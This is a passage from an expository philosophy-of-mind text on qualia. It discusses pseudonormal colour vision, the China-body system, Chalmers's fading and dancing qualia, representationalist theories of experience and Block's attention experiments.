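A thing looks reddish when C₁ is positive and greenish when C₁ is negative. Similarly, it looks yellowish when C₂ is positive and bluish when C₂ is negative.

Some red-green blind people have the normal G-cone pigment in their R-cones, and others have the normal R-cone pigment in their G-cones. In both cases r always equals g, so C₁ is always zero and nothing looks reddish or greenish. On the model of inheritance that Nida-Rümelin cites, different genes cause these two defects, and one person can have both genes, in which case the two pigments are swapped.

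Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tomato produces r = 8, g = 3 and b = 1 in a normal eye, so that C₁ is 5 and C₂ is 10. In an eye with the pigments exchanged, r is 3 and g is 8, so C₁ becomes −5 and C₂ stays at 10. If the rest of the visual system is unchanged, the tomato should look about as greenish to a man with such eyes as it looks reddish to other people. He has called tomatoes "red" all his life and passes for normal, so scientists called his vision pseudonormal. In 1974 Piantanida estimated that about 14 in 10,000 males have it.

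Nida-Rümelin proposes that a philosophical theory should not, without strong reasons, rule out a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously, so her argument does not require that pseudonormal men exist. Whether a pseudonormal man would match other people functionally depends on whether sensations of red and green have different innate effects, for example on the emotions, that learning doesn't override. This is a question for experiment, but a functionalist who relies only on the meanings of colour words has to decide in advance that no red-green inverted person could match the rest of us functionally.

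One reply is that tomatoes look the same to pseudonormal and normal people, and their brains merely realize the same experience in different ways. Nida-Rümelin objects that colour scientists do not describe the case this way. A second reply classifies cones by how they respond to light, so that a G-cone with the R pigment is an R-cone and nobody has the wrong pigment in a cone. She answers that a tomato puts the pseudonormal man's brain in the state that grass produces in other people. It would be mysterious if that state came with a sensation of green in them and a sensation of red in him, when the only difference is the light that caused it.

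On Lewis's account, which ties the role to a population, grass looks red to the pseudonormal man relative to normal people, and green relative to people like himself. Nida-Rümelin thinks this misrepresents the science. Colour scientists assume, as a substantial hypothesis, that a single type of brain state underlies sensations of red in everyone. But on Lewis's definition, this would follow merely from the fact that some state plays the role in normal people.

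Later biological findings favour the proposal about cones. *Intermixing the OPN1LW and OPN1MW Genes Disrupts the Exonic Splicing Code* reports that a random choice between neighbouring genes on the X chromosome determines which pigment each cone of these two types makes, and that the types have no other known molecular difference. *Retinoic acid signaling regulates spatiotemporal specification of human green and red cones* also describes the pigment as the only known difference. If it is the only difference, a G-cone with the wrong pigment is an ordinary R-cone, and a man with "exchanged" pigments has normal colour vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, it is also unlikely that anyone has red-green inverted vision. Nida-Rümelin's point about method still holds, because scientists rejected the hypothesis on the basis of facts about retinas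 that nobody could have learnt by thinking about the word "red".

Smaller differences between people do exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1968 experiment in which Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which light looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish. The answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, so a light that looks slightly bluish to one person can look slightly yellowish to another. But these people also give different answers, so they are not functionally alike.

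### The China-body system

If a causal role doesn't settle how an experience feels, perhaps it doesn't guarantee any feeling at all. Block (1978) accused functionalists of "liberalism", meaning that they attribute minds to things that have none. His most famous example is a body with no brain, controlled by the population of China. In Tye's version, a billion people each have a two-way radio and follow instructions on a vast display in the sky. Each person works like a neuron and the radio links work like synapses, and together they reproduce the causal organisation of a human brain. (A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so each person would have to stand in for about a hundred.) If someone drops a brick on the body's foot, the radio traffic makes it cry out and hop. It seems coherent to suppose that no pain is felt. If that is a real possibility, something can play the pain role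 without any feeling of pain.

William Lycan, a functionalist, replied that our size misleads us. A creature as small as a neuron, trapped inside a human head, would see only cells passing signals to one another, and might be just as sure that nobody there was conscious. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, adds that it is no less surprising that a mass of neurons produces experience, yet it does. These replies give us reason to distrust our first reaction to the China-body system, but not to think that it feels anything. With brains, each of us has direct evidence from one example, our own.

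### Shoemaker's argument from belief and knowledge

Shoemaker tried to settle the matter without relying on anyone's reaction to strange systems. His argument in *Functionalism and Qualia* starts from the fact that being in pain affects what people believe about how they feel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Pain tends to cause the belief that one is in a state that feels a certain way.
2. A state functionally identical to pain would have the same tendency, along with pain's other effects.
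3. So if a state with no feel could be functionally identical to pain, having a feel would make no difference to what a state causes.
4. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to what a state causes.
5. So if absent qualia were possible, nobody could know that any state has a feel, including her own.
6. But people do know how they feel.
7. So absent qualia are impossible.

The fourth premise comes from a causal theory of knowledge. Shoemaker argued that people who talk about how they feel are talking about something they can know. He denied that he was assuming verificationism, the doctrine that a claim nobody could check is meaningless.

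The argument does not rule out inverted qualia. Someone whose colour experience inverted overnight would believe that things looked different, so in her case the difference in feel would have effects. This fits Shoemaker's view that we can define felt qualities functionally as a class but not individually.

Block replied in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980) that the third step does not follow. The feel of pain may be what causes our belief that we are in pain, even if something with no feel could cause the same belief in another system. Similarly, the slots in the combination lock help it open, even though another lock could use magnets instead.

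Block's answer gives the feel of pain a causal role, but it leaves open how we know that we have that feel. The China-body system would be as convinced as we are that it was in pain, and introspection would be no more likely to change its mind than ours. A defender of Block can say that our belief is knowledge because the feel causes it, whereas the system's belief has some other cause. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that knowledge requires being able to tell the two situations apart. Shoemaker defended his conclusion against Block in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, and Tye published an updated version of the argument, with a new thought experiment, in 2006. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye summarizes the reasoning in terms of belief alone. A complete functional duplicate of a person would believe that it felt pain, and nothing could have such beliefs without having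 some experiences. An opponent can deny either claim. Perhaps the radio operators do not together form anything that has beliefs, or perhaps the system falsely believes that it is in pain.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers asks more narrowly whether absent and inverted qualia are compatible with the laws of nature. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly the same kind of experience. He defines a system's functional organisation as how many parts it has, what states each part can be in, how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how they determine outputs.

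He defends it by supposing the opposite and looking for an absurd result. In his thought experiment, a silicon copy of you, called Robot, has your functional organisation but no experience. A surgeon could turn you into something like Robot by small steps. She first replaces one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones. She then replaces a neighbouring neuron, connects the two chips directly, and continues until no neurons remain. At every stage you talk and act as you would have without the surgery. Since you have rich experiences at the start and none at the end, they must either vanish all at once or fade.

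If qualia vanish all at once, then replacing a single neuron switches off a whole field of experience, and putting it back switches the field on again. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely because it would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, Bifurcation and Fading Qualia*, warn philosophers to be careful about assuming that abrupt changes must have abrupt causes. Chalmers had considered systems in which a small change has a very large effect. He argued that the effect still passes through intermediate values, so there would still be cases of faded experience. That is true, but the range of faded experience might be so narrow that replacing a whole neuron would always skip over it. His argument would then require replacing parts of neurons, which he suggests is possible.

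If the experiences fade, then someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint ones. At a basketball game Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise, which he barely hears. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Blind people who deny their blindness make similar mistakes, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Chalmers concludes that we should reject the assumption that led to Joe's case, which is that Robot has no experience.

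John Searle imagined that, as chips replaced your neurons, you might realise in horror that you were going blind while hearing your own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that the horror would have to correspond to something in the system. He argues that the remaining neurons would be doing what they always did, and that Searle would not want to say the chips were producing the new thoughts.

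### Dancing qualia

This argument does not work against inverted qualia. If your silicon copy saw blue where you see red, the people in between you and the copy might see shades of purple, and they could be right about how vivid and varied their experiences were. Chalmers addresses this case with a thought experiment involving a switch.

Replacing a tenth of your brain at a time would produce a series of ten steps from you to the copy. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to get from one to the other, so two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, these can be you, seeing a red apple, and Bill, to whom the apple looks blue. You and Bill differ only in one circuit, which is made of neurons in you and silicon in him. A surgeon installs a copy of Bill's circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that puts one circuit or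 the other in control. When she switches to the silicon circuit, you become almost exactly like Bill, so the apple should start to look blue to you. If she flips the switch back and forth, the apple should look red and blue by turns. Yet your functional organisation stays the same throughout, so you show no surprise and do not judge that anything has happened.

Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than Joe's mistakes. He admits that the argument does not cover systems that run much faster or slower than a brain, or that differ only in their past. A very slight inversion, or one at the unattended edge of vision, might also go unnoticed. He finds none of these exceptions attractive.

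Chalmers also says that if someone performed the experiment, you would report a constant red, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. This seems too strong, because your organisation fixes what you say, and you would report a constant red even if your experience were dancing. The argument rests on the principle that a rational, attentive person notices large changes in her experience. All our ordinary evidence for this principle comes from cases in which the person's functioning also changes, as when she falls asleep. Someone who thinks experience depends on the brain's material could accept the principle for those cases and doubt it for the switch. Chalmers's best answer is that the molecules in our brains change constantly while their functional roles stay the same, so without the principle we would have no reason to deny that our own experiences are dancing now.

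### From a law to an identity

If the arguments succeed, they support a law of nature by which functional organisation determines experience. Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism. Dualists can accept it because a law can relate distinct properties, as the Wiedemann–Franz law relates the thermal and electrical conductivity of metals.

He gives two reasons why the arguments cannot establish more. Fading and dancing qualia are hard to believe in but can be coherently described, so the arguments do not show that they are impossible in the strictest sense. Even if they were, it would follow only that if one system has a certain experience, every system with the same organisation has it too. The arguments start from the fact that your brain has experience, which you know from having it, and do not show that it had to have any.

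Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, observes that Chalmers's principle is consistent with worlds that have different laws, in which functional duplicates differ in experience or have none. An identity between experience and functional organisation would rule such worlds out. Chalmers's principle is also consistent with every conscious system in our world being made of neurons and similar cells, because nothing else may be able to have the right organisation. A functionalist can still argue separately that an identity would be the simplest explanation of why the principle holds, much as Smart argued for identifying sensations with brain processes.

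### Inverts who are physical duplicates

Whether functional inverts are possible under any laws is therefore still open. The usual reason for thinking they are possible is that we can imagine them. Tye points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is an awkward reason for a physicalist to give. We can just as easily imagine that Invert and Nonvert are exact physical duplicates in the same surroundings and that their experiences are inverted relative to each other. A physicalist has to say that this is impossible, so she needs to explain why imagination should be a better guide when the duplicates are only functional.

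She might look for an objection that applies only to physical inverts. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, holds that the hypothesis of inversion between physical duplicates in the same conditions is spurious because of what makes thoughts the thoughts they are. If he is right, and his reasons do not apply equally to functional duplicates, she has the difference she needs between the two cases.

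Or she might rely on her own theory that the felt character of seeing red is a particular neural state. Physical duplicates then cannot be inverted, because they share that state, but functional duplicates can be, because a different state might play the same role in one of them. This position is consistent and resembles the one Levine described, on which the physical nature of a state determines how it feels. But her claim that functional inverts are possible depends on her neural theory, which she would have to defend on other grounds. A functionalist who regards his identification of felt character with a functional role as a posteriori can likewise say that functional inverts are imaginable but impossible, like water that is not H2O.

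Dualists don't have this difficulty, since they think both kinds of inversion are possible. Functionalists who appeal to the meanings of words have to explain why the story of Invert and Nonvert seems to make sense, just as they have to explain why Chalmers's further question does.

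## Identifying felt character with what experience represents

Functional definitions give little information about how red-17 looks. Representationalists instead explain how an experience feels by what it represents. They hold that when someone looks at the rose, her experience presents it as having a certain shade, and the look of red-17 is just that shade.

### Looking for the experience and finding the tree

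The best-known argument for this view begins with introspection. In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, Harman (1990) describes Eloise, who looks at a tree and experiences all the colours she sees as features of the tree and its surroundings, not of her own experience. He predicts that readers who look at a tree and try to attend to intrinsic features of their experience will find only "features of the presented tree", including its position relative to them. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because we seem to look straight through the experience to its object. Tye extends the claim to bodily sensations, holding that a person who attends to a pain in her toe finds only qualities of the toe.

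Transparency seems to hold even when there is nothing to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives the example of someone who sees a ripe tomato and hallucinates an identical one beside it. The two look equally red. If the redness she sees when she looks at the real tomato is the redness of a tomato, then so is the redness of the hallucinated one, although that tomato doesn't exist. Similarly, a person who has just looked at a flashbulb may experience a green after-image when nothing in the room or in her brain is green. Her experience represents a green spot that doesn't exist, just as a story about Pegasus represents a winged horse that never existed. Many physicalists find the theory attractive because it can explain such experiences without nonphysical objects.

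It is less clear how transparency is supposed to show that there are no qualia, in the sense of intrinsic features of experience that we are directly aware of. Stoljar (2004), in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. When people try to attend to intrinsic features of their experience, they find only features of what it presents.
2. So people become aware of the intrinsic features of their experience by attending to the things and qualities it represents.
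3. So people are not directly aware of any intrinsic features of their experience.

Block objects that the move from 1 to 2 generalises from favourable examples. If you close your eyes in daylight, he says, you may find it easy to attend to your experience. He adds that we can be aware of things we are not attending to. When a refrigerator falls silent, people often realise they had been hearing it for some time. Stoljar thinks these objections either fail to address the argument, which denies only direct awareness, or settle too little, because Harman still seems right about ordinary colour vision, where believers in qualia most want to find them.

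Stoljar himself rejects the move from 2 to 3. He suggests that we are indirectly aware of a fact when we learn it by way of another fact. If I see that my filing cabinet is in my office, I attend to the cabinet, but I don't work out its location from another fact, and philosophers usually treat such knowledge as direct. Similarly, I may attend to the cabinet when I think about my experience of it and still know directly what the experience is like. Stoljar admits that the cabinet is part of the fact about its location but not part of my experience, though he doesn't think this difference matters. A representationalist might say that it does, because it would be odd to learn about the intrinsic features of one thing by looking at another.

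Step 3 does not entail representationalism, because experiences might have intrinsic features that we know about only indirectly. Tye therefore offers the last step as an inference to the best explanation, and adds that felt character and content vary together. In his version of this observation, as Bourget and Mendelovici (2013) describe it in *Tracking representationalism*, your experience would feel different if the tomato came to look a different colour. Frank Jackson makes the converse claim, that experiences never differ in feel without also differing in what they represent. If Jackson's claim has no exceptions, representationalism explains why. Most objections to the theory are attempted counterexamples to his claim.

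### What representationalists add to content

Almost everyone accepts weak representationalism, which says only that experiences with a felt character also represent something. Block can accept it for vision while holding that visual experiences also have felt features beyond what they represent. Strong representationalism is disputed. It says that the felt character of an experience is nothing more than its representing a certain content in a certain way, and that this way can be described in functional or other physical terms.

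Strong representationalists mention a way of representing because content alone doesn't seem to be enough. You can represent red by seeing it, thinking about it or writing the word "red" on a blackboard. Pure representationalists, who hold that content is enough, have to find some difference in content between seeing red and thinking about it. Most representationalists, including Lycan and the American philosopher Fred Dretske, are impure, which means they add a condition on how the state represents. Lycan adds a different condition for each sense, and he thinks each condition consists in a functional role. Dretske and Tye use one set of conditions for all experiences.

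Representationalists also disagree about whether the content of experience depends on a person's surroundings. If it does (the "wide" view), two people alike in every molecule could have experiences that feel different because their surroundings or histories differ. On the "narrow" view, which Chalmers holds, their experiences must feel the same.

### Felt character as tracking

Wide representationalism allows a physicalist theory of felt character in two steps. The first identifies felt character with a kind of content, and the second identifies content with a relation between inner states and the features of the world that they track, or reliably respond to. Bourget and Mendelovici call this tracking representationalism. They have doubts about it, but think no other kind of theory comes close to specifying which feel goes with which physical state. On this theory, a scientist could in principle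 find out how a brain state feels by finding out what it tracks.

The second step must allow for experiences that misrepresent things. In Dretske's version, a state represents a feature if it has the function of indicating that feature. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still represents the tank as full when it is empty, because its makers put it there to indicate the level of fuel. Dretske thinks evolution gave our sensory states their functions in a similar way. Tye instead holds that a creature's state represents that something is so if, in optimal conditions, the creature would be in that state when and only when it was so, and because it was so. A white wall under a red lamp may put you in the state that represents red, but the conditions are then not optimal, so your experience misrepresents the wall.

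Tye summarised his conditions on felt content in the acronym PANIC, for "poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content":

- The content is poised if it stands ready to make a direct difference to beliefs and desires.
- It is abstract if no particular object is part of it. Two tomatoes can look exactly alike, so the look of a tomato can't involve that very tomato.
- It is nonconceptual if a person can represent it without having concepts for everything in it. Someone can see red-17, for example, without being able to recognise that shade again.
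- Intentional content is what the state represents, which Tye explains by tracking.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye places this content at the output of early visual processing, where its results become available to thought. A person who recognises a telescope and a child who does not will see much the same surfaces, edges and colours from the same spot, so the telescope looks much the same to both.

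Bourget and Mendelovici list four states that all represent red. Tye's conditions separate them as follows:

| State that represents red | Does it feel like seeing red? | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing something red | Yes | None |
| Thinking about red | No | Nonconceptual |
| A belief about red that you are not currently thinking about | No | Nonconceptual |
| Unconscious processing of red early in the visual system | No | Poised |

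Dretske's conditions are similar. He counts a content as nonconceptual if an innate sensory system represents it, and requires that the state have the function of supplying information to the systems we think with.

On either version, the redness in your experience of a tomato is a physical property of the tomato's surface, perhaps a disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres. Bourget and Mendelovici object that this disposition seems utterly unlike the redness we experience, and that nothing in a damaged toe seems much like the painfulness of pain. A representationalist can reply, as Smart did about sensations and brain processes, that the identity is a posteriori. That reply is no worse here than it was for Smart, but moving the quality from the brain to the tomato does not remove the difficulty.

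### Tye's redness and Speaks's pen

Tye later went further, writing in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009) that "the phenomenal character of the experience of red just is red", and so is out there in the world. He argued from transparency, the claim that introspection makes us aware only of qualities that our experience represents external things as having. Since introspection also makes us aware of phenomenal character, he concluded that phenomenal character must be one of those qualities.

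Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, tested this claim on his red pen. If redness is a phenomenal character, then the pen has a phenomenal character, and there seems to be something it is like to be the pen. Tye answered that an experience has redness as its character more in the way a word has a meaning than in the way a pen has a colour. Like the word "red", an experience of red represents redness without being red. What it is like for a person depends on which qualities her experiences represent, and a pen has no experiences.

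Speaks thinks this answer avoids the absurd conclusion but gives up the new theory. Representationalists had always said that what it is like for a person depends on which qualities her experiences represent. They used "phenomenal character" for a property of the experience, such as representing red. Tye accepts that experiences have this property, but he now uses the phrase for the colour itself. As a test, Speaks proposes replacing "phenomenal character" in Tye's claims with "quality that the experience represents". Other representationalists will accept all the resulting sentences, so the two sides disagree only about a word. By the same test, the claim that pain is C-fibre stimulation is substantive, because its supporters will say that C-fibre stimulation is a mental property and dualists will deny this.

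If Speaks is right, Tye has not shown how introspection can make us aware of what it is like to see red. Redness is not what it is like to see red, and transparency rules out introspecting the property of representing redness. The older version of the theory also has this problem, because it identifies felt character with a property that introspection never reveals if transparency is true.

### Blur, distance and moods

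Blurred vision seems to be an exception to Jackson's claim. When a short-sighted woman takes off her glasses, a sign across the road looks different, but she doesn't think the sign itself has become fuzzy. Smith (2007) argues in *Translucent experiences* that blur raises an objection to transparency that can't be answered. Dretske responds that her experience does represent fuzzy objects. His response makes it hard to explain why seeing a sharp picture blurrily is unlike seeing a blurry picture clearly.

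Tye explains the difference by how much each experience represents. When you look at a blurry picture through good glasses, your experience represents exactly where each fuzzy edge begins and ends, but when you look at a sharp picture without them, it represents only that an edge lies somewhere within a band. Keith Allen suggests instead that a blurred experience represents a thing as having several boundaries at once. Representationalists can answer the objection without agreeing on the details, because a person with blurred vision can read less of the sign, so her experience plausibly represents less. Smith could still reply that missing detail is not enough to explain why the person's vision seems blurred to her rather than just less informative.

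Christopher Peacocke offered another apparent exception. Two trees at different distances may look the same size, yet the nearer one takes up more of the visual field. Representationalists reply that the experience represents the trees' distances as well as their heights, and perhaps also the angle each tree fills from where the viewer stands, which is a real relation between the viewer and the tree.

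Moods are harder to explain in terms of representation, since free-floating anxiety doesn't seem to be about anything. In 1995 Tye suggested that moods represent departures from the body's normal balance, and in 2008 that at least some represent the world in general as having emotional qualities. Angela Mendelovici proposes that moods represent the same qualities as emotions do, without representing any object as having them. Anxiety could, for example, represent that something bad is about to happen, but that content seems to be a small part of how anxiety feels, and a calm person can believe the same thing.

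Pain raises a similar problem. Tye takes a pain to represent damage in some part of the body and to represent it as bad. Nerves could track bodily damage, but damage doesn't seem to include the awfulness of pain. Badness seems closer to the feeling, but it is unclear how a state could track it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that under morphine the throbbing quality of a pain can remain while the distress and the wish for it to stop go away, and that different neural systems produce each. Lycan can therefore treat the throbbing as part of what the pain represents and the awfulness as a functional matter. A physicalist can accept this concession, but it means that representation accounts for only part of how a pain feels.

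### Inverted Earth and Swampman

Tracking theories face a further difficulty, because they make the feel of an experience depend on things outside the person. Block's Inverted Earth is a planet where everything has the colour complementary to its colour here. The sky is yellow and ripe tomatoes are green, but the inhabitants call the sky "blue" and the tomatoes "red". Scientists take you there in your sleep and fit you with lenses that invert colours. The lenses cancel the change, so the yellow sky puts your brain in the same state as the blue sky did at home, and you notice no difference.

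If you stayed there for many years, the state that a blue sky used to cause in you would come to track yellow things. If the content of a state is whatever it now normally tracks, your experience of the sky would then represent it as yellow. But it seems that the sky would still look the same to you as it always did. The content of your experience would have changed while its feel stayed the same, so the feel can't be the content.

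Dretske can deny that the content changes. On his theory, a species' evolution determines what its states have the function of indicating, and moving to another planet doesn't change that. But he then has trouble with Swampman, an imaginary creature of Donald Davidson's. Lightning strikes a log in a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on Dretske's theory his states have no functions and represent nothing, and he feels nothing even if he burns his hand and screams. Most people find this very hard to believe.

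| What fixes the content of an experience | Does the traveller's experience of the sky change? | Can Swampman feel anything? |
|---|---|---|
| What the state evolved to indicate | No | No |
| What the state now tracks | Yes, though she doesn't notice | Yes |

Tye tried in 2000 to give an account that avoids both unwelcome answers, but Bourget and Mendelovici find it implausibly ad hoc.

Some representationalists accept that the traveller's experience changes. Block objects that she can remember how the sky looked on past birthdays, and that these memories give her good reason to think nothing has changed. Lycan and Tye reply that the contents of her memories have changed too. When she says that the sky looks as blue as ever, she now means yellow, and she falsely remembers that it always looked yellow. This reply is consistent, but it requires a rational, attentive person to miss a large change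 in her own experience, which Chalmers found so hard to believe about dancing qualia. The change is also hard to picture, because if the look of the sky moved gradually from blue to yellow, we might expect it to pass through green. Defenders answer that her beliefs about blue come to be about yellow without ever being about green, and that her experiences could do the same.

Another response is to adopt a narrow view of content, on which the traveller's experience keeps its content because her brain is in the same state. This fits our intuitions about both cases, but a narrow theorist can't explain content by what a state tracks alone, so she needs a different explanation of content for the second step. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, Papineau gives up the first step as well. He holds that conscious sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential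 relation to any further objects or properties.

Narrow views also make it easier to see how feelings cause behaviour. If you see a tomato and reach for it, events inside your body at the time should be enough to explain why your arm moves. On a tracking theory, the felt character of your experience consists partly in a relation to tomatoes or to your distant ancestors, and that relation can't move your arm directly. Dretske accepts this and uses felt character to explain other things, such as why the internal state occurs when red things are around.

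### Attention and apparent contrast

These cases are imaginary, but Block has also used experiments. In *Attention alters appearance* (2004), Carrasco, Ling and Read studied how attention affects the way striped patches look. The contrast of such a patch depends on the brightness of its lightest and darkest parts, and a common measure is

> contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

If the lightest part has a brightness of 61 units and the darkest 39, for example, the contrast is 22%.

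*Attention and Mental Paint* (Block 2010) describes the procedure. Volunteers kept their eyes on a central point for half a second, and then a dot flashed briefly on the left, on the right or in the centre. The experimenters told them to ignore the dot, but a flash to one side draws attention there involuntarily. Two striped patches then appeared, one on each side, with their stripes tilted one way or the other. The volunteers had to report the tilt of whichever patch had more contrast, so the experimenters could infer from their answers which patch looked higher in contrast.

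Attention made a patch look higher in contrast than it was. A 22% patch on the attended side looked equal to a 28% patch on the other side, and at lower contrasts a 6% patch looked equal to an 8.5% one. The effect was equally large when the volunteers had to report the tilt of the lower-contrast patch, so they were not just favouring the side with the dot. The effect disappeared when the experimenters lengthened the gap between the dot and the patches from 53 to 500 milliseconds, by which time the attention drawn by the dot would have faded.

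A later experiment by Ling and Carrasco also suggests that attention changes perception, not just judgement. After looking at tilted stripes for a while, people see upright stripes as leaning slightly the other way, and higher contrast makes this after-effect stronger. Attending to stripes of 70% contrast strengthened it as much as raising their contrast to between 81% and 84%.

Block points out that a patch with 22% contrast looks different when you attend to it, even though its contrast stays the same. A representationalist has to say that the two experiences differ in content. But if one represents the contrast as 22% and the other as something else, at least one of them is an illusion, and Block thinks neither is. He compares loudness, which depends on a sound's duration and frequency as well as its intensity, so two sounds of equal intensity can differ in loudness without either misleading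 us.

The representationalist might say instead that experiences represent a range of contrasts, so that both can be accurate. But an attended 22% patch looks the same as an unattended 28% patch, so the two experiences should have the same content. A range that makes both accurate must then include both 22% and 28%. Block argues that experience isn't that vague, because someone who attends to the point midway between the two patches can easily see that they differ. He concludes that experience has felt qualities beyond what it represents, which he calls "mental paint", borrowing Harman's phrase.

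Representationalists have replied in several ways. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* argues that anyone who accepts the experimental finding must make the same choice between illusion and vagueness, so the finding gives no special reason to reject representationalism. Rik Hine argues that representationalists have a plausible answer based on a point Block concedes about selective attention, in which we pick out some features of a scene over others. Chalmers had suggested that in a simpler case, where someone shifts attention between two red lights, the experience might represent the attended light as more salient. Block answers that in Carrasco's experiments attention changes how much contrast the patch seems to have.

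Representationalists can also accept that one of the experiences is an illusion, since an error of six percentage points is small and the visual system makes larger ones. But they then need to say which one. If we see contrast correctly when we attend, then we slightly misperceive most of what we see at any moment, since we attend to only a little of it. If we see it correctly when we don't attend, then attending to something makes us less accurate about its contrast. A tracking theorist who defines content by optimal conditions has to decide how much attention is optimal, and nothing in the experiments favours one amount over another. The findings are therefore more awkward for tracking theories than for representationalism in general.

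### Similarity in experience and in the world

Adam Pautz, following C. L. Hardin, uses similarities among experiences to argue that the colors we experience are not ways of reflecting light (reflectances). To most people, blue looks more like purple than like green. If these colors were reflectances, then by Leibniz's law the reflectances would have the same order of similarity. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reflectance of blue things is more like that of green things than that of purple things. Pautz holds that the order of similarity among experiences does match the order among the neural responses that underlie them.

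Smell shows larger mismatches between stimulus and experience. The molecule carvone has two mirror-image forms, with the same atoms joined in the same way, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Pain would be a similar case if its intensity rose in step with brain activity but at a quite different rate from the temperature of whatever was burning the skin. In each case, measuring the nervous system would better predict how the experience felt than measuring the stimulus would.

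One reply is that experience can be wrong about resemblance. It may represent blue as more like purple than like green when the reverse is true. But an error that everyone makes under optimal conditions is hard to explain on Tye's account, in which a state represents whatever causes it and always goes with it under those conditions.

A better reply is that the theory has picked the wrong external properties. Perhaps blue is a more complicated property than a type of reflectance, and purple things share more of it than green things do. Similarly, a pain might represent the danger to the skin, which need not rise in proportion to temperature. This could work, but a representationalist is likely to find the right properties by looking at how our receptors and nerves group things. Pautz could then say that the nervous system explains why those properties matter to how things look, and that they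 have no natural unity apart from it. The evidence counts against the idea that we could infer how an experience feels from a physical description of the things it tracks, but it doesn't refute representationalism, since a narrow representationalist can accept all of it.

### When the same content is not felt

A person can represent red without experiencing it, as happens when the early visual system processes colours unconsciously. Block therefore separates two questions: what makes consciously seeing red different from consciously seeing green, and what makes consciously seeing red different from registering it unconsciously. Representationalists answer the first by saying that the two experiences differ in content. But seeing red consciously and registering it unconsciously may have the same content, so most representationalists have to answer the second question in some other way.

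Tye answers that felt content is poised to affect beliefs and desires. A Venus flytrap responds to flies but feels nothing, because it has no beliefs or desires for its states to affect. He takes a similar view of blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but do better than chance when pressed to guess what is there. Bourget and Mendelovici credit Block with the opposite view, that blindsight seems to show that content can be poised and nonconceptual without being felt. The disagreement is partly about what "poised" means. If a patient learnt to trust her guesses, and so regularly formed true beliefs about what was in front of her, the information would be affecting her beliefs. Tye could say that it did so only indirectly, through her guesses, but he would have to explain why a more direct route should make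 the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing.

Lycan holds that a state's content determines which quality is present, and that a further awareness of the state determines whether anyone feels it. For example, a daydreaming driver may stop at a red light without noticing that she has done so. On Lycan's view, her visual state has the quality red because it represents red in the way that vision does, but there is nothing it is like for her to have it until she is aware of it. Some philosophers explain this awareness as a thought about one's own state. Pure representationalists such as Bourget and Mendelovici instead try to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states by content alone. One possibility is that unconscious states represent things less determinately than experiences do, for instance as reddish but not as the specific shade red-17.

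If being poised turns content into feeling, then representationalists rely on a functional role to explain why there is any feeling at all, and they face the absent qualia objection again. Block's China-body system could have a state that tracks damage to its foot and is ready to affect whatever serves as its beliefs and desires. Anyone who doubted that the right causal organisation was enough for the system to feel pain has the same reason to doubt that this state is enough. Chalmers avoids the problem by holding that experiences represent in a special phenomenal way that we can't reduce to any function. A physicalist can't accept that answer, because this way of representing would be what she set out to explain.

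## Locating a felt quality by its similarities to others

Red-17 looks more like red-18 than like orange, and more like orange than like blue. Functional definitions based on common sense gave every shade a role with the same pattern. But an experimenter can measure how similar each shade looks to every other, and the pattern of similarities may differ from shade to shade. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think these similarities together determine how each shade looks.

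### From judgements to a map

The experimenter starts by asking people to compare things. She might ask which of two colours looks more like a third, how different two colours look on a scale from 0 to 7, or just whether they can tell two colours apart. The smallest change a person can detect is called a just noticeable difference. For weights it is about 2%, according to *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre 2022). People can tell 50 grams from 51, but at 100 grams they need a difference of 2 grams. The distance between two weights can be measured by counting the just noticeable differences between them. There are about 35 from 50 to 100 grams and about 35 from 100 to 200, so the two gaps are equal by this measure, though the second is twice as large in grams.

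The experimenter then enters the distances in a table, called a distance matrix, with a row and a column for each item. The last step is to turn the table into a map. Suppose that colours A and B differ by 1, B and C by 2, and A and C by 2.5. Put A and B one centimetre apart, draw a circle of radius 2 centimetres around B and another of radius 2.5 centimetres around A, and put C where the circles cross. They cross twice, which gives two maps that are mirror images. Either will do, because only the distances matter. With dozens of colours, no arrangement fits every judgement exactly, so a computer looks for the positions that fit best and adds dimensions if a flat map fits poorly. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.

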